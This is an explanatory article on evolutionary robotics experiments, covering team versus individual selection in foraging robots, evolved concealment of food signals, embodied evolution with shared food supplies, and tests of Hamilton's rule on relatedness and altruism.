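Suppose an ordinary robot collects an average of 0.4 small tokens per trial and one exceptional robot collects 1.6. Under individual selection, the exceptional robot is four times as likely as an ordinary one to become a parent in any draw. Under team selection, its chance depends on its team's total, which is 1.6 + 9 × 0.4 = 5.2, compared with 4 for a team of ten ordinary robots. It is therefore only 1.3 times as likely to become a parent as a robot in an ordinary team, and its nine ordinary team-mates get the same advantage.

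*Evolution of Cooperation in Artificial Ants* (Waibel, 2007) describes a similar weakness in simulated insect colonies. The program bred from randomly chosen members of the best 30 per cent of colonies, and a colony's efficiency was only weakly heritable when its members were unrelated.

The program also breaks up the teams it selects. In the foraging experiments, it filled each place in a new heterogeneous team with a separate draw from the old population, so the offspring of ten robots that worked well together did not stay together.

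*Evolution of division of labor in artificial societies* (Lichocki, 2013) studied how much this reshuffling matters. The experiments used lists instead of robots in an arena. Each list was a team of 1,000 members drawn from 10,000 possible types, scored by how closely it matched a target mix. The program selected whole teams and then exchanged members between them in one of two ways. In free swapping, a member could move to any position in the other team. In restricted swapping, it could only change places with the member in the same position.

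Free swapping produced new combinations but continually broke up good ones. Even two perfect teams could both become worse after exchanging members. Restricted swapping preserved good teams, but the population became uniform before it had found the best mix. Using free swapping for the first 500 generations and restricted swapping for the next 500 gave better results than either method alone for all three target mixes Lichocki tried.

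According to Lichocki, algorithms that put separate genomes into random teams and reward the members jointly closely resemble free swapping, and the thesis lists the work of Waibel and colleagues as one example. Team selection may therefore have been weak in the foraging experiments partly because of how the program assembled new teams. The comparison is limited because Lichocki's team members did not interact and could not exploit one another.

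### The change of payment at generation 300

Heterogeneous teams under individual selection had neglected the large tokens. The way fitness was awarded might have caused this, but the robots might also have found it too difficult to learn to move a large token together. Waibel and colleagues therefore let the robots learn to cooperate first and then changed how fitness was awarded.

The experiment used the arena with both sizes of token, the full population of 1,000 robots and ten trials per team. For the first 300 generations, the two robots that carried a large token each received five points for it, and the other robots received none. By generation 300, the teams were collecting a significantly higher proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones, so robots with different genomes could evidently learn to work together under individual selection.

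From then on, a large token paid one point to each of the ten members. Its total value was still ten points, and nothing else about the task changed. Applied to the earlier example, in which A and B deliver a large token and C delivers a small one, the new rule has the following effect:

| Robot | Points before the change | Points after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, carries the large token | 5 | 1 |
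| B, carries the large token | 5 | 1 |
| C, carries a small token | 1 | 2 |
| Each of the seven idle robots | 0 | 1 |
| Whole team | 11 | 11 |

The robots behave as before and the team's total is the same, but C moves from third place to first, while A and B drop to the level of the idle robots. Robots like C therefore left more offspring than their team-mates, and fewer robots went for the large tokens with each generation. This must also have made it harder for those that still did to find a partner.

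Cooperation collapsed quickly. By generation 500, the teams were collecting a significantly smaller proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones, and team fitness had fallen significantly. The tokens were still worth the same to the team, so the drop in fitness must have come from the robots' behaviour.

The average robot was worse off too, since its score is a tenth of its team's. Selection did not prevent this, because the program fills the same number of places in every generation, however low the scores are. As Waibel and colleagues point out, a genome spreads if it does better than its competitors, even if all of them do worse than their ancestors.

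Some robots kept moving large tokens after the change. The researchers attribute this to the robots' simple neural networks, which could not reliably tell the two sizes apart. A robot looking for small tokens would sometimes have pushed against a large one, and occasionally another robot must have pushed against the same one.

The experiment does not show how much of the collapse came from selection against carrying large tokens and how much from the loss of selection for it. Under the new rule, carriers gained no more fitness than idle team-mates, so selection did little to preserve their skill, and mutation alone could have eroded it even if there had been nothing else to collect. The small tokens probably mattered, since heterogeneous teams in cooperative foraging learned to move large tokens when fitness was shared in the same way. Switching the rule in an arena without small tokens would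 have separated the two effects.

The payment rule had no such effect on teams of clones, because A, B and C would all carry the same genome. It also had no such effect on heterogeneous teams under team selection, because the program chose parents by team total alone, and the total in the example is 11 points under both rules.

### The case for clones

Waibel and colleagues concluded that homogeneous teams are a safe choice when a task doesn't call for specialists and the designer can't easily tell how much cooperation it will need. The 2007 thesis contains a fuller set of recommendations, which depend on whether the designer knows what each robot contributed:

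| Task | Clones, individual selection | Clones, team selection | Heterogeneous, individual selection | Heterogeneous, team selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots can work alone, contributions known | Possible drawbacks | Possible drawbacks | Suitable | Not recommended |
| Robots must cooperate, contributions known | Possible drawbacks | Suitable | Possible drawbacks | Not recommended |
| Either kind of task, contributions unknown | Possible drawbacks | Suitable | Not recommended | Not recommended |

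Clones under individual selection were rated lower than clones under team selection, although they did equally well in all three tasks. The lower rating seems to reflect the researchers' caution about selection schemes other than the roulette wheel. Under those schemes, individual selection could favour a genome that produces one outstanding robot and nine poor ones. In a test of this possibility in the 2009 paper, only the best 30 per cent could become parents, but the two levels of selection still gave similar results in every task.

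The selection rule can also influence whether the value of help changes cooperation. Lichocki compared five common rules in a simulated game in which each individual either gave up some of its own score to help its partner or refused. Cooperation increased with relatedness under all five rules, but making help more valuable changed the average level of cooperation only under rules that chose parents in proportion to their scores. Raising the value of a large token may therefore revive cooperation under roulette-wheel selection but not under tournament selection.

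The main disadvantage of clones is that they test fewer genomes, so evolution may settle on a mediocre solution too early. Waibel and colleagues recommend using many homogeneous teams to prevent this.

Teams of clones have also carried large tokens outside the simulation. Waibel evolved teams of six for an arena with eight small and two large tokens, then transferred the best team from each of 40 runs to real robots. Overall fitness fell by 35 per cent. The real robots collected 73 per cent fewer small tokens than the simulated ones but more than four times as many large ones. The clones therefore still cooperated as real robots, although the simulation poorly predicted how many tokens of each size a team would collect. These tests did not include heterogeneous teams or a change in how tokens were rewarded, so they do not show whether the collapse would occur in real robots.

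Waibel and colleagues name two limits to their advice. They did not study teams whose members are partly related, which biologists had found could overcome the cost of cooperating. Nor did any of their tasks reward robots for specialising. (They also cite experiments with signalling robots, which compared the same four combinations, as support for their guidelines.)

### When a team needs specialists

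Teams of clones can do much worse than teams of unrelated robots if a robot's genome dictates its job. Waibel simulated colonies of 100 insects that had to divide themselves among five tasks. In one version, each insect's genes fixed its task, so all the insects in a colony of clones did the same thing. With frequent disturbances, colonies of clones reached an average fitness of about 22, compared with 84 for colonies of unrelated insects. The program selected whole colonies in both cases. Selecting whole teams of unrelated members worked badly in the foraging experiments, but it can therefore work well when success depends on having the right mix of members.

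The clones did much better when insects could respond to the colony's needs. If every worker on one task disappeared, the need for that task grew and the replacements took it up. Colonies of clones then reached a fitness of almost 100 under the same frequent disturbances, slightly above the 95 that colonies of unrelated insects reached.

Robots with identical controllers can divide their work in a similar way. In *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015) placed teams of four simulated robots in an arena where they had to fetch items from the top of a slope. The robots climbed the slope at a tenth of their level-ground speed, but items dropped on it slid quickly to the bottom. The best arrangement was for two robots to stay at the top and drop items while the other two carried them to the nest.

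The fitness function counted only the items that reached the nest, and all four robots in a team had the same genome. In 13 of 22 evolutionary runs, most items were handled by more than one robot on their way to the nest. The robots had no permanent roles. A robot that found an item at the bottom of the slope took it to the nest, and one that found nothing there drove on to the top. The best evolved team collected an average of 135 items, not significantly fewer than the 144 collected by a hand-programmed team of two droppers and two collectors. Ferrante and colleagues made the task easier for evolution by supplying ready-made behaviours such as driving towards a light.

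In other experiments, Tuci and colleagues found that teams of five robots with different genomes outperformed clones because they could carry out the required subtasks at the same time. *Emergence of specialized Collective Behaviors in Evolving Heterogeneous Swarms* (Van Diggelen, De Carlo and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work.

Van Diggelen and colleagues tried a compromise in which they encoded two neural networks in a single genome and gave one to each half of a swarm of 20 robots. The robots had to find the brightest part of an arena, although each could measure the light only at its own position. The fitness function averaged the light level across all the robots, and the program copied the genome for the swarm as a whole. The two halves evolved different behaviours, and the swarm performed more reliably with both than with either alone. Neither half could outreproduce the other, so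 this method allows specialisation without the competition that ended cooperation in the foraging teams.

Evolving specialists is not always worth the effort. In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) evolved droppers, collectors and generalists separately on a version of the slope task, with three runs for each. Pairs of identical generalists brought more objects to the nest than pairs with one dropper and one collector. The specialist pairs had to find and grasp each object twice, and if one robot did its part badly, the other could not make up for it.

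The specialists' training may have put them at a disadvantage. Their trials lasted one minute and the generalists' four, so two specialists together had half as much simulated practice per trial as one generalist. Leopardi and colleagues had also evolved every robot alone in the arena. When a dropper or collector strayed from its own end and met its partner, it received sensor readings it had never encountered and behaved unpredictably. Neither robot had a chance to profit from a partner's work during evolution, even though such a pair can look like a team in which one member does less than its share.

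## Robots that mislead or hide information near food

The foraging robots could harm their team only by neglecting the large tokens. Robots that can signal may also harm it by sending team-mates to the wrong place. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, gave robots a blue light and examined how their use of it evolved under each of the four combinations of team composition and level of selection.

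### Food, poison and a blue light

Ten simulated robots started at random positions in an arena 3 metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light, visible across the whole arena. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each one, which was grey for food and black for poison. Each robot had a ring around its body that could light up blue, and a camera that detected red and blue light from all directions.

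A trial lasted one minute, divided into 1,200 steps. A robot gained a point for each step at the food and lost one for each step at the poison. As a fraction of the maximum, its score was

$$P_i=\frac{t_{\text{food}}-t_{\text{poison}}}{1200},$$

averaged over ten trials. The blue light cost nothing and earned nothing. The robots still affected one another's scores, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

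The neural network had three outputs, two for the robot's tracks and one for its light. Its inputs were the amounts of red and blue in each quarter of the camera's view, a food detector, a poison detector and a constant. The light came on whenever the weighted sum of these inputs was positive. Evolution could change only the 33 connection weights (30 in the 2007 description, which has no constant input).

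Each condition had 20 runs of 500 generations, with 100 teams in each generation. Parents came from the 200 best robots under individual selection and from all members of the 20 best teams under team selection. Control runs repeated each condition with the blue lights disabled.

### What evolved in each condition

Without lights, robots in all four conditions evolved to find the food and stay there. Homogeneous teams did better under team selection than under individual selection, although roulette-wheel selection would have made the two equivalent. The difference probably arose because the program selected only the top scorers, so one lucky clone could carry a mediocre genome into the next generation.

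Mitri (2009) reports in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* that robots with lights performed 7.1 to 16.7 per cent better than the controls in three conditions. In heterogeneous teams under individual selection, they performed 4.7 per cent worse.

| Team composition | Level of selection | Where robots tended to light up | Time lit while at the poison | Late switches to food signals | Effect of lights on performance |
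|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | Team | Food in 12 runs, poison in 8 | 82.3% | 0 runs | Higher |
| Homogeneous | Individual | Food or poison, depending on the run | 18.3% | 3 runs | Higher |
| Heterogeneous | Team | Food or poison, depending on the run | 24.0% | 1 run | Higher |
| Heterogeneous | Individual | Away from the food | no result given | not applicable | Lower |

*Time lit at the poison refers to runs in which robots signalled poison. Late switches are those in the last 200 generations.*

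In homogeneous teams under team selection, robots' responses to blue light matched what it signalled. Robots approached it in all 12 runs with food signals and avoided it in seven of the eight with poison signals. Food signals led to scores about 30 per cent higher than poison signals, probably because a feeding robot can keep its light on and the blue light remains visible when a crowd hides the red. Yet no run with poison signals switched to food signals in the last 200 generations. Lighting up at the food would have repelled team-mates, and approaching blue light would have led robots to the poison. In the other two conditions where lights helped, the poison signals were weaker and four runs switched.

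In heterogeneous teams under individual selection, robots tended to emit blue light away from the food in all 20 runs. In 17 of those runs, they still tended to approach blue light rather than avoid it. Floreano and colleagues tested this by placing a robot 50 centimetres from a stationary lit one and checking whether the first had moved closer after ten steps, or half a second. They called the signalling deceptive and suggested that the attraction arose early in evolution, when robots lit up at random and most of them were at the food.

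### How an accidental cue became costly

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this explanation. They first made every robot emit blue light at random half the time, wherever it was. Blue light soon became stronger near the food because successful robots gathered there. After nine generations, robots were significantly attracted to blue light.

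Biologists call such accidental information a cue and reserve "signal" for behaviour that evolved because of its effect on others. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes the main challenge in evolving communication as getting a signal and a suitable response to appear together, since either may be useless or harmful alone. The cue overcomes this obstacle because the robots could evolve a response to it before any of them had evolved a signal.

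To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from most to least blue. They then recorded how often the food lay in each, up to the moment the robot reached it. If $p_q$ is the share of time for rank *q*, the information index is

$$I=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}},\qquad H=-\sum_{q=1}^{4}p_q\ln p_q,\qquad H_{\max}=\ln 4.$$

The index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if the quarter containing it always has the same rank for blueness. For example, if the food is in the bluest quarter 50 per cent of the time, in each of the next two 20 per cent of the time and in the least blue 10 per cent of the time, the index is 0.12.

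The researchers then let lighting evolve. The robots again began by lighting up about half the time, and the index rose to a peak of 0.12 at generation 16, then fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up at the food than at the poison, and in almost every generation they were also less likely to light up at the food than elsewhere in the arena.

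Emitting light at the food lowered a robot's score because it attracted competitors. Suppose that more than eight robots (*n*) compete equally for the eight places at the food. Each can then feed for 8/*n* of the time, so a ninth robot cuts everyone's share from 100 to 89 per cent and a tenth cuts it to 80. A robot whose light attracts the ninth therefore loses 11 points in every 100 steps. Losses could start earlier, since robots may push each other before all the places are full. The points that a team-mate gains do much less to reduce the robot's chance of selection, because that team-mate is only one of 999 competitors for 200 places among the parents.

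Robots therefore evolved to go dark at the food even though light was not part of their score. They earned points by feeding, so they evolved to stay at the food, where their lights marked its location. Robots that approached blue light then found food sooner and left more offspring. Once this response was common, a lit robot at the food attracted others and fed less than a dark one, so dark robots left more offspring. Team selection changes this last step, because a newcomer that takes a free place at the food adds to the team's total score, on which reproduction depends. In a team of clones, the newcomer also has the same genome as the robot that attracted it.

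### Why the light never went out

In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up at the food, but 11.2 per cent were still lit for more than half their time there. The robots also varied in how they responded to blue light. About a third moved away from it, while another third or so approached it more than twice as strongly as the average robot.

Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a loss of selection pressure. A light at the food harms the robot emitting it only if other robots respond. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so lighting up did less harm. Mutation, which flipped an average of 2.6 of the 264 bits in each new genome, kept producing robots that lit up. The direct evidence for weaker selection is modest. Selection against lighting up at the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue, but the average correlation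 was only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

The researchers also cut the mutation and crossover rates to a hundredth from generation 250. Lighting at the food fell from 12 to 8 per cent of the time, which suggests that mutation had been sustaining part of it. The information index did not fall significantly, because the robots also became better foragers and more of them gathered at the food.

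A rough calculation shows why approaching blue light could still help a robot find food. Suppose eight robots at the food are lit 12 per cent of the time and two robots elsewhere are lit half the time. Each group then shows about one light on average, but the disc at the food covers only about 2 per cent of the arena, so blue light is still most concentrated there.

### Does "deception" fit?

Mitri defines a deceptive signal as one that evolved because it leaves its receivers worse off than individuals that do not receive it. By that standard, Mitri concludes, the robots concealed information but did not evolve to deceive. National Geographic nevertheless headlined its account of the 2009 experiments *Robots evolve to deceive one another*.

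The 4.7 per cent loss seems to support the headline, since the robots would have done better without lights. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3 per cent of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light, which scored 0.01 on average, compared with 0.29 for robots with the most successful response. But if 2.3 per cent of the population each score 0.28 lower, the overall average falls by only about 0.006, or 2 per cent of 0.29. These robots therefore seem to account for about half the loss, and some of the rest may come from robots misled by lights elsewhere.

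The evidence that robots hid the food is stronger than the evidence that they lured rivals away from it. Producing light carried no fitness penalty in itself, so robots may have lit up away from the food because there was little selection against it. If luring rivals had greatly improved fitness, lighting away from the food should have become more common than it was at the start. Mitri and her co-authors instead describe a decline in lighting that was steeper near the food than elsewhere. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping every robot dark at the food and letting only its lighting elsewhere evolve.

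The controllers compute very little. Suppose the constant input adds 0.3 to the sum for the light, the food detector has a strength of −0.8 and the other inputs contribute nothing. Away from the food, the sum is 0.3 and the light is on. At the food, the detector reads 1, the sum drops to −0.5 and the light goes off. When the robot leaves, the detector's value shrinks by 5 per cent at each step, so the light comes back on after 20 steps, or one second.

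This robot would behave exactly the same if it were alone in the arena, although an observer might infer that it hides its find and then leads the others astray. Its network has no representation of what other robots believe and no input for their scores. The word "deception" can describe only the behaviour's effect on other robots and why it spread. Some definitions are stricter. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2024), in *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots*, describe signals as intentionally produced, which would exclude these lights if "intentionally" has its everyday sense.

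### Exploiting others and free-riding on them

A robot that follows other robots' lights to the food and then keeps its own light off is free-riding on information. A robot whose light draws rivals away from the food exploits them, because it gains by making them act against their own interests. Covering the robot's light would distinguish the two cases. The other robots would get better at finding food if the light had been drawing them away, but they would do no worse without a free-rider's light, which was already off near the food.

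Most of the dark robots at the food fit the description of free-riders. But unlike the idle robots in the token experiments, they could lose feeding time to the team-mates they helped.

*Emergence of Swarming Behavior* describes a clearer case of free-riding among simulated foraging agents that spent energy on signals. The researchers silenced five randomly chosen agents by changing only the connections to their signal output. The silent agents could still use the others' signals, and they gradually took over the population without needing to mislead anyone. As the signallers disappeared, the clustering that their signals had supported disappeared too.

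However, individual selection does not always eliminate signalling. In *Signalling and the Evolution of Cooperative Foraging in Dynamic Environments*, simulated foragers reproduced according to their own success minus a penalty for signalling. Signallers could persist if there were enough of them at the start, and the main simulations began with eight in a population of 512.

### Signals between relatives and partners

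Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) later repeated the harmful result in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, using smaller teams of eight robots with room for six at the food. They selected robots individually and mixed clones with other robots to produce five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1, with 30 populations at each level. In the control, robots could light up but could not see blue light.

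Unrelated robots that could see blue light scored lower than blind ones, and their lights were a less reliable guide to the food. The blind robots' lights remained an accidental cue to the food because nothing selected against lighting up there. In robots that could see, reliability and performance rose with relatedness, as expected from Hamilton's rule, although performance did not improve further between a relatedness of 0.75 and 1. Relatedness had no significant effect on the performance of blind robots, which suggests that it helped the sighted robots by changing their signals. The pattern was similar when robots lost 0.04 points for each step with the light on.

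The amount of signalling was a poor guide to its usefulness. When emitting light carried no fitness penalty, populations that lit up more tended to perform worse if the robots were unrelated but better if they were clones.

An accidental cue can also become a useful signal when sender and receiver share a score. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) evolved pairs of simulated agents on a ring with a nest and five feeding sites. Only the sender could detect which site had food, and it could signal only while both agents were in the nest. The pair's score was the fraction of time the receiver spent at the site with food near the end of each trial.

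In 38 of the 40 populations, performance depended on when the signal began, and in 21 it depended on how long the signal lasted, although the researchers had expected the signal's strength to indicate the site. Senders returned sooner from nearby sites, so at first their arrival time revealed the food's location by accident, much as the crowd of lit robots had done. Selection preserved this information because the sender gained whenever the receiver found food. Receivers spent 47 per cent of the scored time at the right site, compared with about 20 per cent when communication was impossible.

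When Bernard and colleagues made all senders move at the same speed and in the same direction, the pairs evolved to use signal strength, and the figure rose to 51 per cent. But they took 42 times as many generations to do better than pairs without communication. When senders could move freely, the timing cue was available so early that the better code never evolved.

Cazenille and colleagues extend the argument about conflicting interests to robots that learn from one another while they work. In such swarms, successful behaviours spread from robot to robot, and signals compete as other behaviours do. A robot whose own reward differs from the team's may therefore learn to communicate less effectively to gain an advantage over its competitors.

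## Shared food supplies and the effect of genetic relatedness

In most of the evolutionary experiments described so far, a central program scored the robots, chose the parents and filled the next generation. A swarm out of reach of such a program has to do all this itself. In embodied evolution, robots pass genomes to one another when they meet, and each replaces its own controller. In *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018) reserve the term for systems where no central authority selects parents, controllers change while the robots work, and all the robots act and evolve at the same time in the same environment.

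Some versions still have a fitness function, which each robot calculates from its own onboard measurements. In versions without one, a genome spreads if the robots that carry it keep running and meet other robots, and their behaviour matters only through its effect on these two things.

### How genomes spread without scores

Jean-Marc Montanier and Nicolas Bredeche used an algorithm of the second kind, called mEDEA (minimal environment-driven distributed evolutionary adaptation). Every robot runs the same steps:

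1. It starts a generation with one active genome and an empty store for other genomes.
2. At each time step, it broadcasts a slightly mutated copy of its active genome over a short range and stores any genomes it receives from nearby robots.
3. After a fixed number of steps (400 in the experiments below), it deletes its active genome.
4. It picks a genome at random from its store, makes that one active and empties the store.

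The choice in the last step is random, yet some genomes still spread at the expense of others. Suppose robot A meets both B and C, but B and C never meet. B and C have each stored only A's genome, so both must adopt it. A has stored one genome from each and adopts one of them, each with a 50 per cent chance. Apart from small mutations, A's genome now controls two robots instead of one, and either B's or C's genome has disappeared.

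A robot whose battery runs out loses its genome and stands still until a passing robot gives it a new one. A robot that has stopped can't pass on its genome, so robots evolve to find food even though nobody scores them on it.

### A food supply that robots can exhaust

In a tragedy of the commons, many individuals draw on one limited supply, each gains by taking more, and together they ruin it. The classic example is a pasture where every farmer adds cows until the grass is gone. In *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, Montanier and Bredeche (2011) created a similar situation for 100 simulated robots in an arena with 800 food items.

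Each robot burned one unit of energy per step and could store up to 800. An item offered up to 50 units, and one output of the robot's neural network determined how much of it to take. The item then vanished for a time that depended on *E*, the amount taken:

$$\text{delay}=\frac{E}{50}\,L.$$

The researchers set *L*, the longest possible delay before an item returned. If *L* was 400 steps, an item returned after 400 steps if a robot had emptied it, and after 240 if the robot had taken 30 units.

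They measured restraint as the energy a robot could have stored but left behind:

$$\text{restraint}=\max\big(0,\ \min(50,\ 800-E_{\text{battery}})-E\big).$$

A robot with 600 units in its battery has room for all 50, so if it takes 38, its restraint is 12. A robot with 790 units has room for only ten, so if it takes ten, its restraint is zero, even though it leaves 40 behind. Montanier and Bredeche call restraint the "cost of altruism". Restraint leaves a robot with less energy, but lowers its fitness only if the robot later runs short.

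They tried 16 values of *L* from 25 to 400, with 600 runs of 800 generations for each. When *L* was below 100, the median restraint was close to zero. From 100 upwards, robots regularly left food they could have stored. As conditions became harsher, fewer robots stayed active, but restraint did not keep rising. The researchers describe the evolved robots as greedy where food is plentiful and altruistic where it is scarce.

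Part of this contrast may come from how restraint is measured. A robot with a full battery scores zero however much food it leaves. In the easy settings, the robots harvested more energy than they burned, so many of them probably had nearly full batteries, and any restraint they showed would barely have affected their scores.

Small bites also may not help the other robots. In the long run, a robot has to eat one unit per step. If it takes 50 units at a time, it needs an item every 50 steps and removes each one for *L* steps. If it takes ten, it needs an item every ten steps and removes each one for *L*/5 steps. Either way, it keeps an average of *L*/50 items out of the arena, assuming that items grow back in full. When *L* is 400, that is eight items per robot, so 100 robots would need all 800. Small bites leave more food for others only if they stop robots from filling their batteries beyond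 their needs or from taking food they have no room for.

Another experiment suggests that the evolved robots were more restrained than was good for the population. Montanier and Bredeche evolved robots for 1,000 generations with *L* at 400, then suddenly lowered it to 200. The number of active robots rose and restraint fell. Over the following generations, restraint rose and the number of active robots fell until both returned to the levels that had evolved in earlier runs with *L* at 200. For a short time, more selfish robots had survived better than the ones that replaced them. The researchers could not fully explain this, but they suggest that the selfish robots may have been too few to take over before the others adapted.

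Montanier and Bredeche also replaced the random choice of a robot's next genome with a "kin-tournament", in which the robot compared three genomes from its store and adopted the one most similar to the genome it had just used. This roughly doubled restraint at both *L* = 200 and *L* = 400. Populations died out about as often as before, but fewer robots stayed active. They take the rise in restraint as evidence that altruism increases with relatedness. However, the tournament also let a genome win by resembling its predecessor, so its success depended less on reaching many robots, which may have weakened selection for good foraging.

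### Staying near relatives

Relatives can also end up together because they don't travel far. Biologists therefore expect altruism to be more common where individuals disperse less. Montanier and Bredeche (2013), in *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion*, looked for this link by fixing the robots' restraint and letting only their movement evolve. Robots had to leave 5 of the 50 units in each item in one set of 500 runs, and 40 in another. *L* stayed at 25 for the first 400,000 steps and then rose by 80 every 4,000 steps until the population died out.

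In harsh conditions, the robots that left 40 units of food roamed more widely than those that left 5, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Hunger is a likely reason, since leaving 40 units meant a meal that lasted only 10 steps instead of 45. The researchers mention the number of active robots, the amount of food and the regrowth delay as possible causes.

To remove these differences, the researchers took genomes from step 600,000 and replayed them under identical conditions. Food was plentiful, robots could take all of it, no robot reproduced, and robots kept moving even with an empty battery. In this replay, the robots that had evolved with the higher restraint covered less ground and met fewer robots than the others did. Many of them circled in one area.

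This agrees with the theory, but kin selection may not be the reason. When a robot takes only ten units of food, the food returns after a fifth of the full delay, so a robot that feeds this way would benefit from circling in one place even if all its neighbours were unrelated to it. The researchers also inferred closer relatedness from the robots' movements instead of measuring it.

In a third set of runs, restraint could evolve as well. It stayed at zero while food was plentiful, rose as soon as conditions worsened and then hovered around 5 units, however long the delay became. Up to about step 580,000, more populations survived with restraint fixed at 5 than with either alternative. From about step 600,000 to step 700,000, a fixed restraint of 40 worked best, because *L* by then exceeded 4,000 steps and the 800 items could feed only about ten robots. Populations with evolving restraint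 were hardly ever the worst of the three, but late in the run they evolved too little restraint, whereas the robots of 2011 had evolved too much. Without a fitness function, evolution may favour some restraint, but there is little reason to expect it to produce the amount that keeps the most robots running.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton published a formula in 1964 for when altruism should spread:

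$$rB>C.$$

*C* is the fitness an altruist gives up, *B* is the fitness the recipients gain, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Full siblings have a relatedness of ½, so helping a sibling spreads only if the sibling gains more than twice the fitness the helper loses. For cousins, with a relatedness of ⅛, the gain must be more than eight times the loss.

The rule also fits Sober and Wilson's example, in which each altruist gave up 1 unit of fitness to spread 5 over the rest of its group, so *C* = 1 and *B* = 5. Relatedness can be calculated as van Veelen (2018) does in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, by taking the probability that an altruist's companion is also an altruist and subtracting the same probability for a selfish individual. The average altruist had 67 altruists among its 99 companions and the average selfish member had 32, so

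$$r=\frac{67}{99}-\frac{32}{99}\approx0.35,\qquad rB\approx1.77.$$

This is more than 1, and the altruists' share did rise. If each altruist had spread only 2 units, *rB* would have been 0.71 and their share would have fallen.

Biologists can rarely do such a calculation in nature. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues explain in *Evolution of Altruistic Robots* that nobody had yet tested the theory quantitatively in the wild because all three quantities are hard to measure. Researchers can choose these values in a simulation.

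### Robots that could share their points

Waibel and colleagues did this in their 2011 test. They simulated groups of eight foraging robots with eight food items, all small enough for one robot to push. The neural network had two outputs for the wheels and a third that determined whether the robot kept the points for an item or shared them. A kept item brought *C* points to the robot that had delivered it. A shared item brought that robot nothing and divided *B* points equally among the other seven. If robot *i* kept $k_i$ items and robot *j* shared $s_j$, the score of robot *i* was

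$$f_i=C\,k_i+\frac{B}{7}\sum_{j\neq i}s_j.$$

The program drew single robots as parents from all 200 groups, with probability proportional to this score. The score is the robot's ordinary individual fitness, although Waibel and colleagues call it "inclusive fitness". Wild and West (2026) explain in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that inclusive fitness excludes the particular help an individual gets from its neighbours and includes the effects it has on them, weighted by relatedness. If the program had credited robots for helping their relatives, it would have built Hamilton's rule into the test.

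The researchers varied relatedness by giving groups different mixtures of clones. In a group of three clones of one kind, three of another and two of a third, six robots each have two clones of themselves among their seven companions, and the other two each have one. The average chance that a companion is a clone is therefore (6 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(8 × 7) = 0.25.

| Clones in a group of eight | Relatedness | Most genomes that 200 groups can test |
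|---|---|---|
| Eight of one kind | 1 | 200 |
| Seven and one | 0.75 | 400 |
| Six, one and one | 0.54 | 600 |
| Three, three and two | 0.25 | 600 |
| None | 0 | 1,600 |

They combined these five levels of relatedness with five cost-to-benefit ratios, the lowest of which was 0.01. (At a ratio of zero, unrelated robots would have gained nothing by foraging, and many populations died out.) For each of the 25 combinations, 20 populations evolved for 500 generations.

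Suppose a kept item is worth 1 point and a shared one 2, so *C*/*B* is 0.5. In a group with a relatedness of 0.25, a robot has an average of 1.75 clones among its seven companions. By sharing, it gives up 1 point and brings its clones 1.75 × 2/7 = 0.5 points, so its genome has a net loss. With a relatedness of 0.75, its 5.25 clones receive 1.5 points, so its genome has a net gain. Hamilton's rule predicts that robots will share when *r* is greater than *C*/*B*.

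As predicted, the robots in every case evolved to share almost nothing when *r* was lower than *C*/*B* and almost everything when it was higher. Mutation kept the level of sharing slightly away from 0 and 100 per cent. The further *r* was from *C*/*B*, the closer the robots came to one of these extremes.

Relatedness varied in steps of about 0.25, so these results locate the switch only roughly. The four combinations in which *r* equalled *C*/*B* provide a finer check, because sharing should then neither benefit nor harm a genome. In these combinations, the robots still shared about half their items on average, as they had at the start. The level of sharing also differed widely between populations, with a standardised variance more than ten times that in the other combinations. This pattern would be expected if the level had changed by chance alone.

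The robots' genetics made them a harder test of Hamilton's rule than a simple model would have been. Many derivations of the rule assume that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently. But when Waibel and colleagues mutated 4,000 evolved robots in each of two combinations, a single mutation changed foraging performance by more than 25 per cent in over 40 per cent of the robots. In almost 60 per cent, the mutation's effect depended on whether the robot also carried another mutation. About four in ten of the mutations that changed how much a robot shared also changed how well it foraged.

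Winfield attributes the quantitative confirmation to the experiments with small and large tokens. But those experiments compared only clones with unrelated robots, so they could not show at what level of relatedness altruism begins.

### The dispute over the rule

Biologists disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, traces the latest dispute to a 2010 article in *Nature* in which Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson questioned the value of inclusive fitness for explaining social behaviour. One critical reply had 137 signatories. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, repeated that the concept is of limited value and accused its defenders of dubious mathematics. The two sides are closer on relatedness. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015),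 in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, say the critics accept that relatedness matters and argue only that other factors decide the outcome when it is high and constant. Queller, Rong and Liao reply that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of *B* and *C*. In the counterfactual method, a researcher compares the fitness of an individual and its recipients when the individual helps with their fitness when it does not. The rule can then fail if the effect of helping depends on what the others do. In the regression method, the researcher fits a linear equation to the fitness of the whole population and uses its coefficients as *B* and *C*. According to van Veelen, the rule can never fail under this definition, whatever the true relationship between behaviour and fitness.

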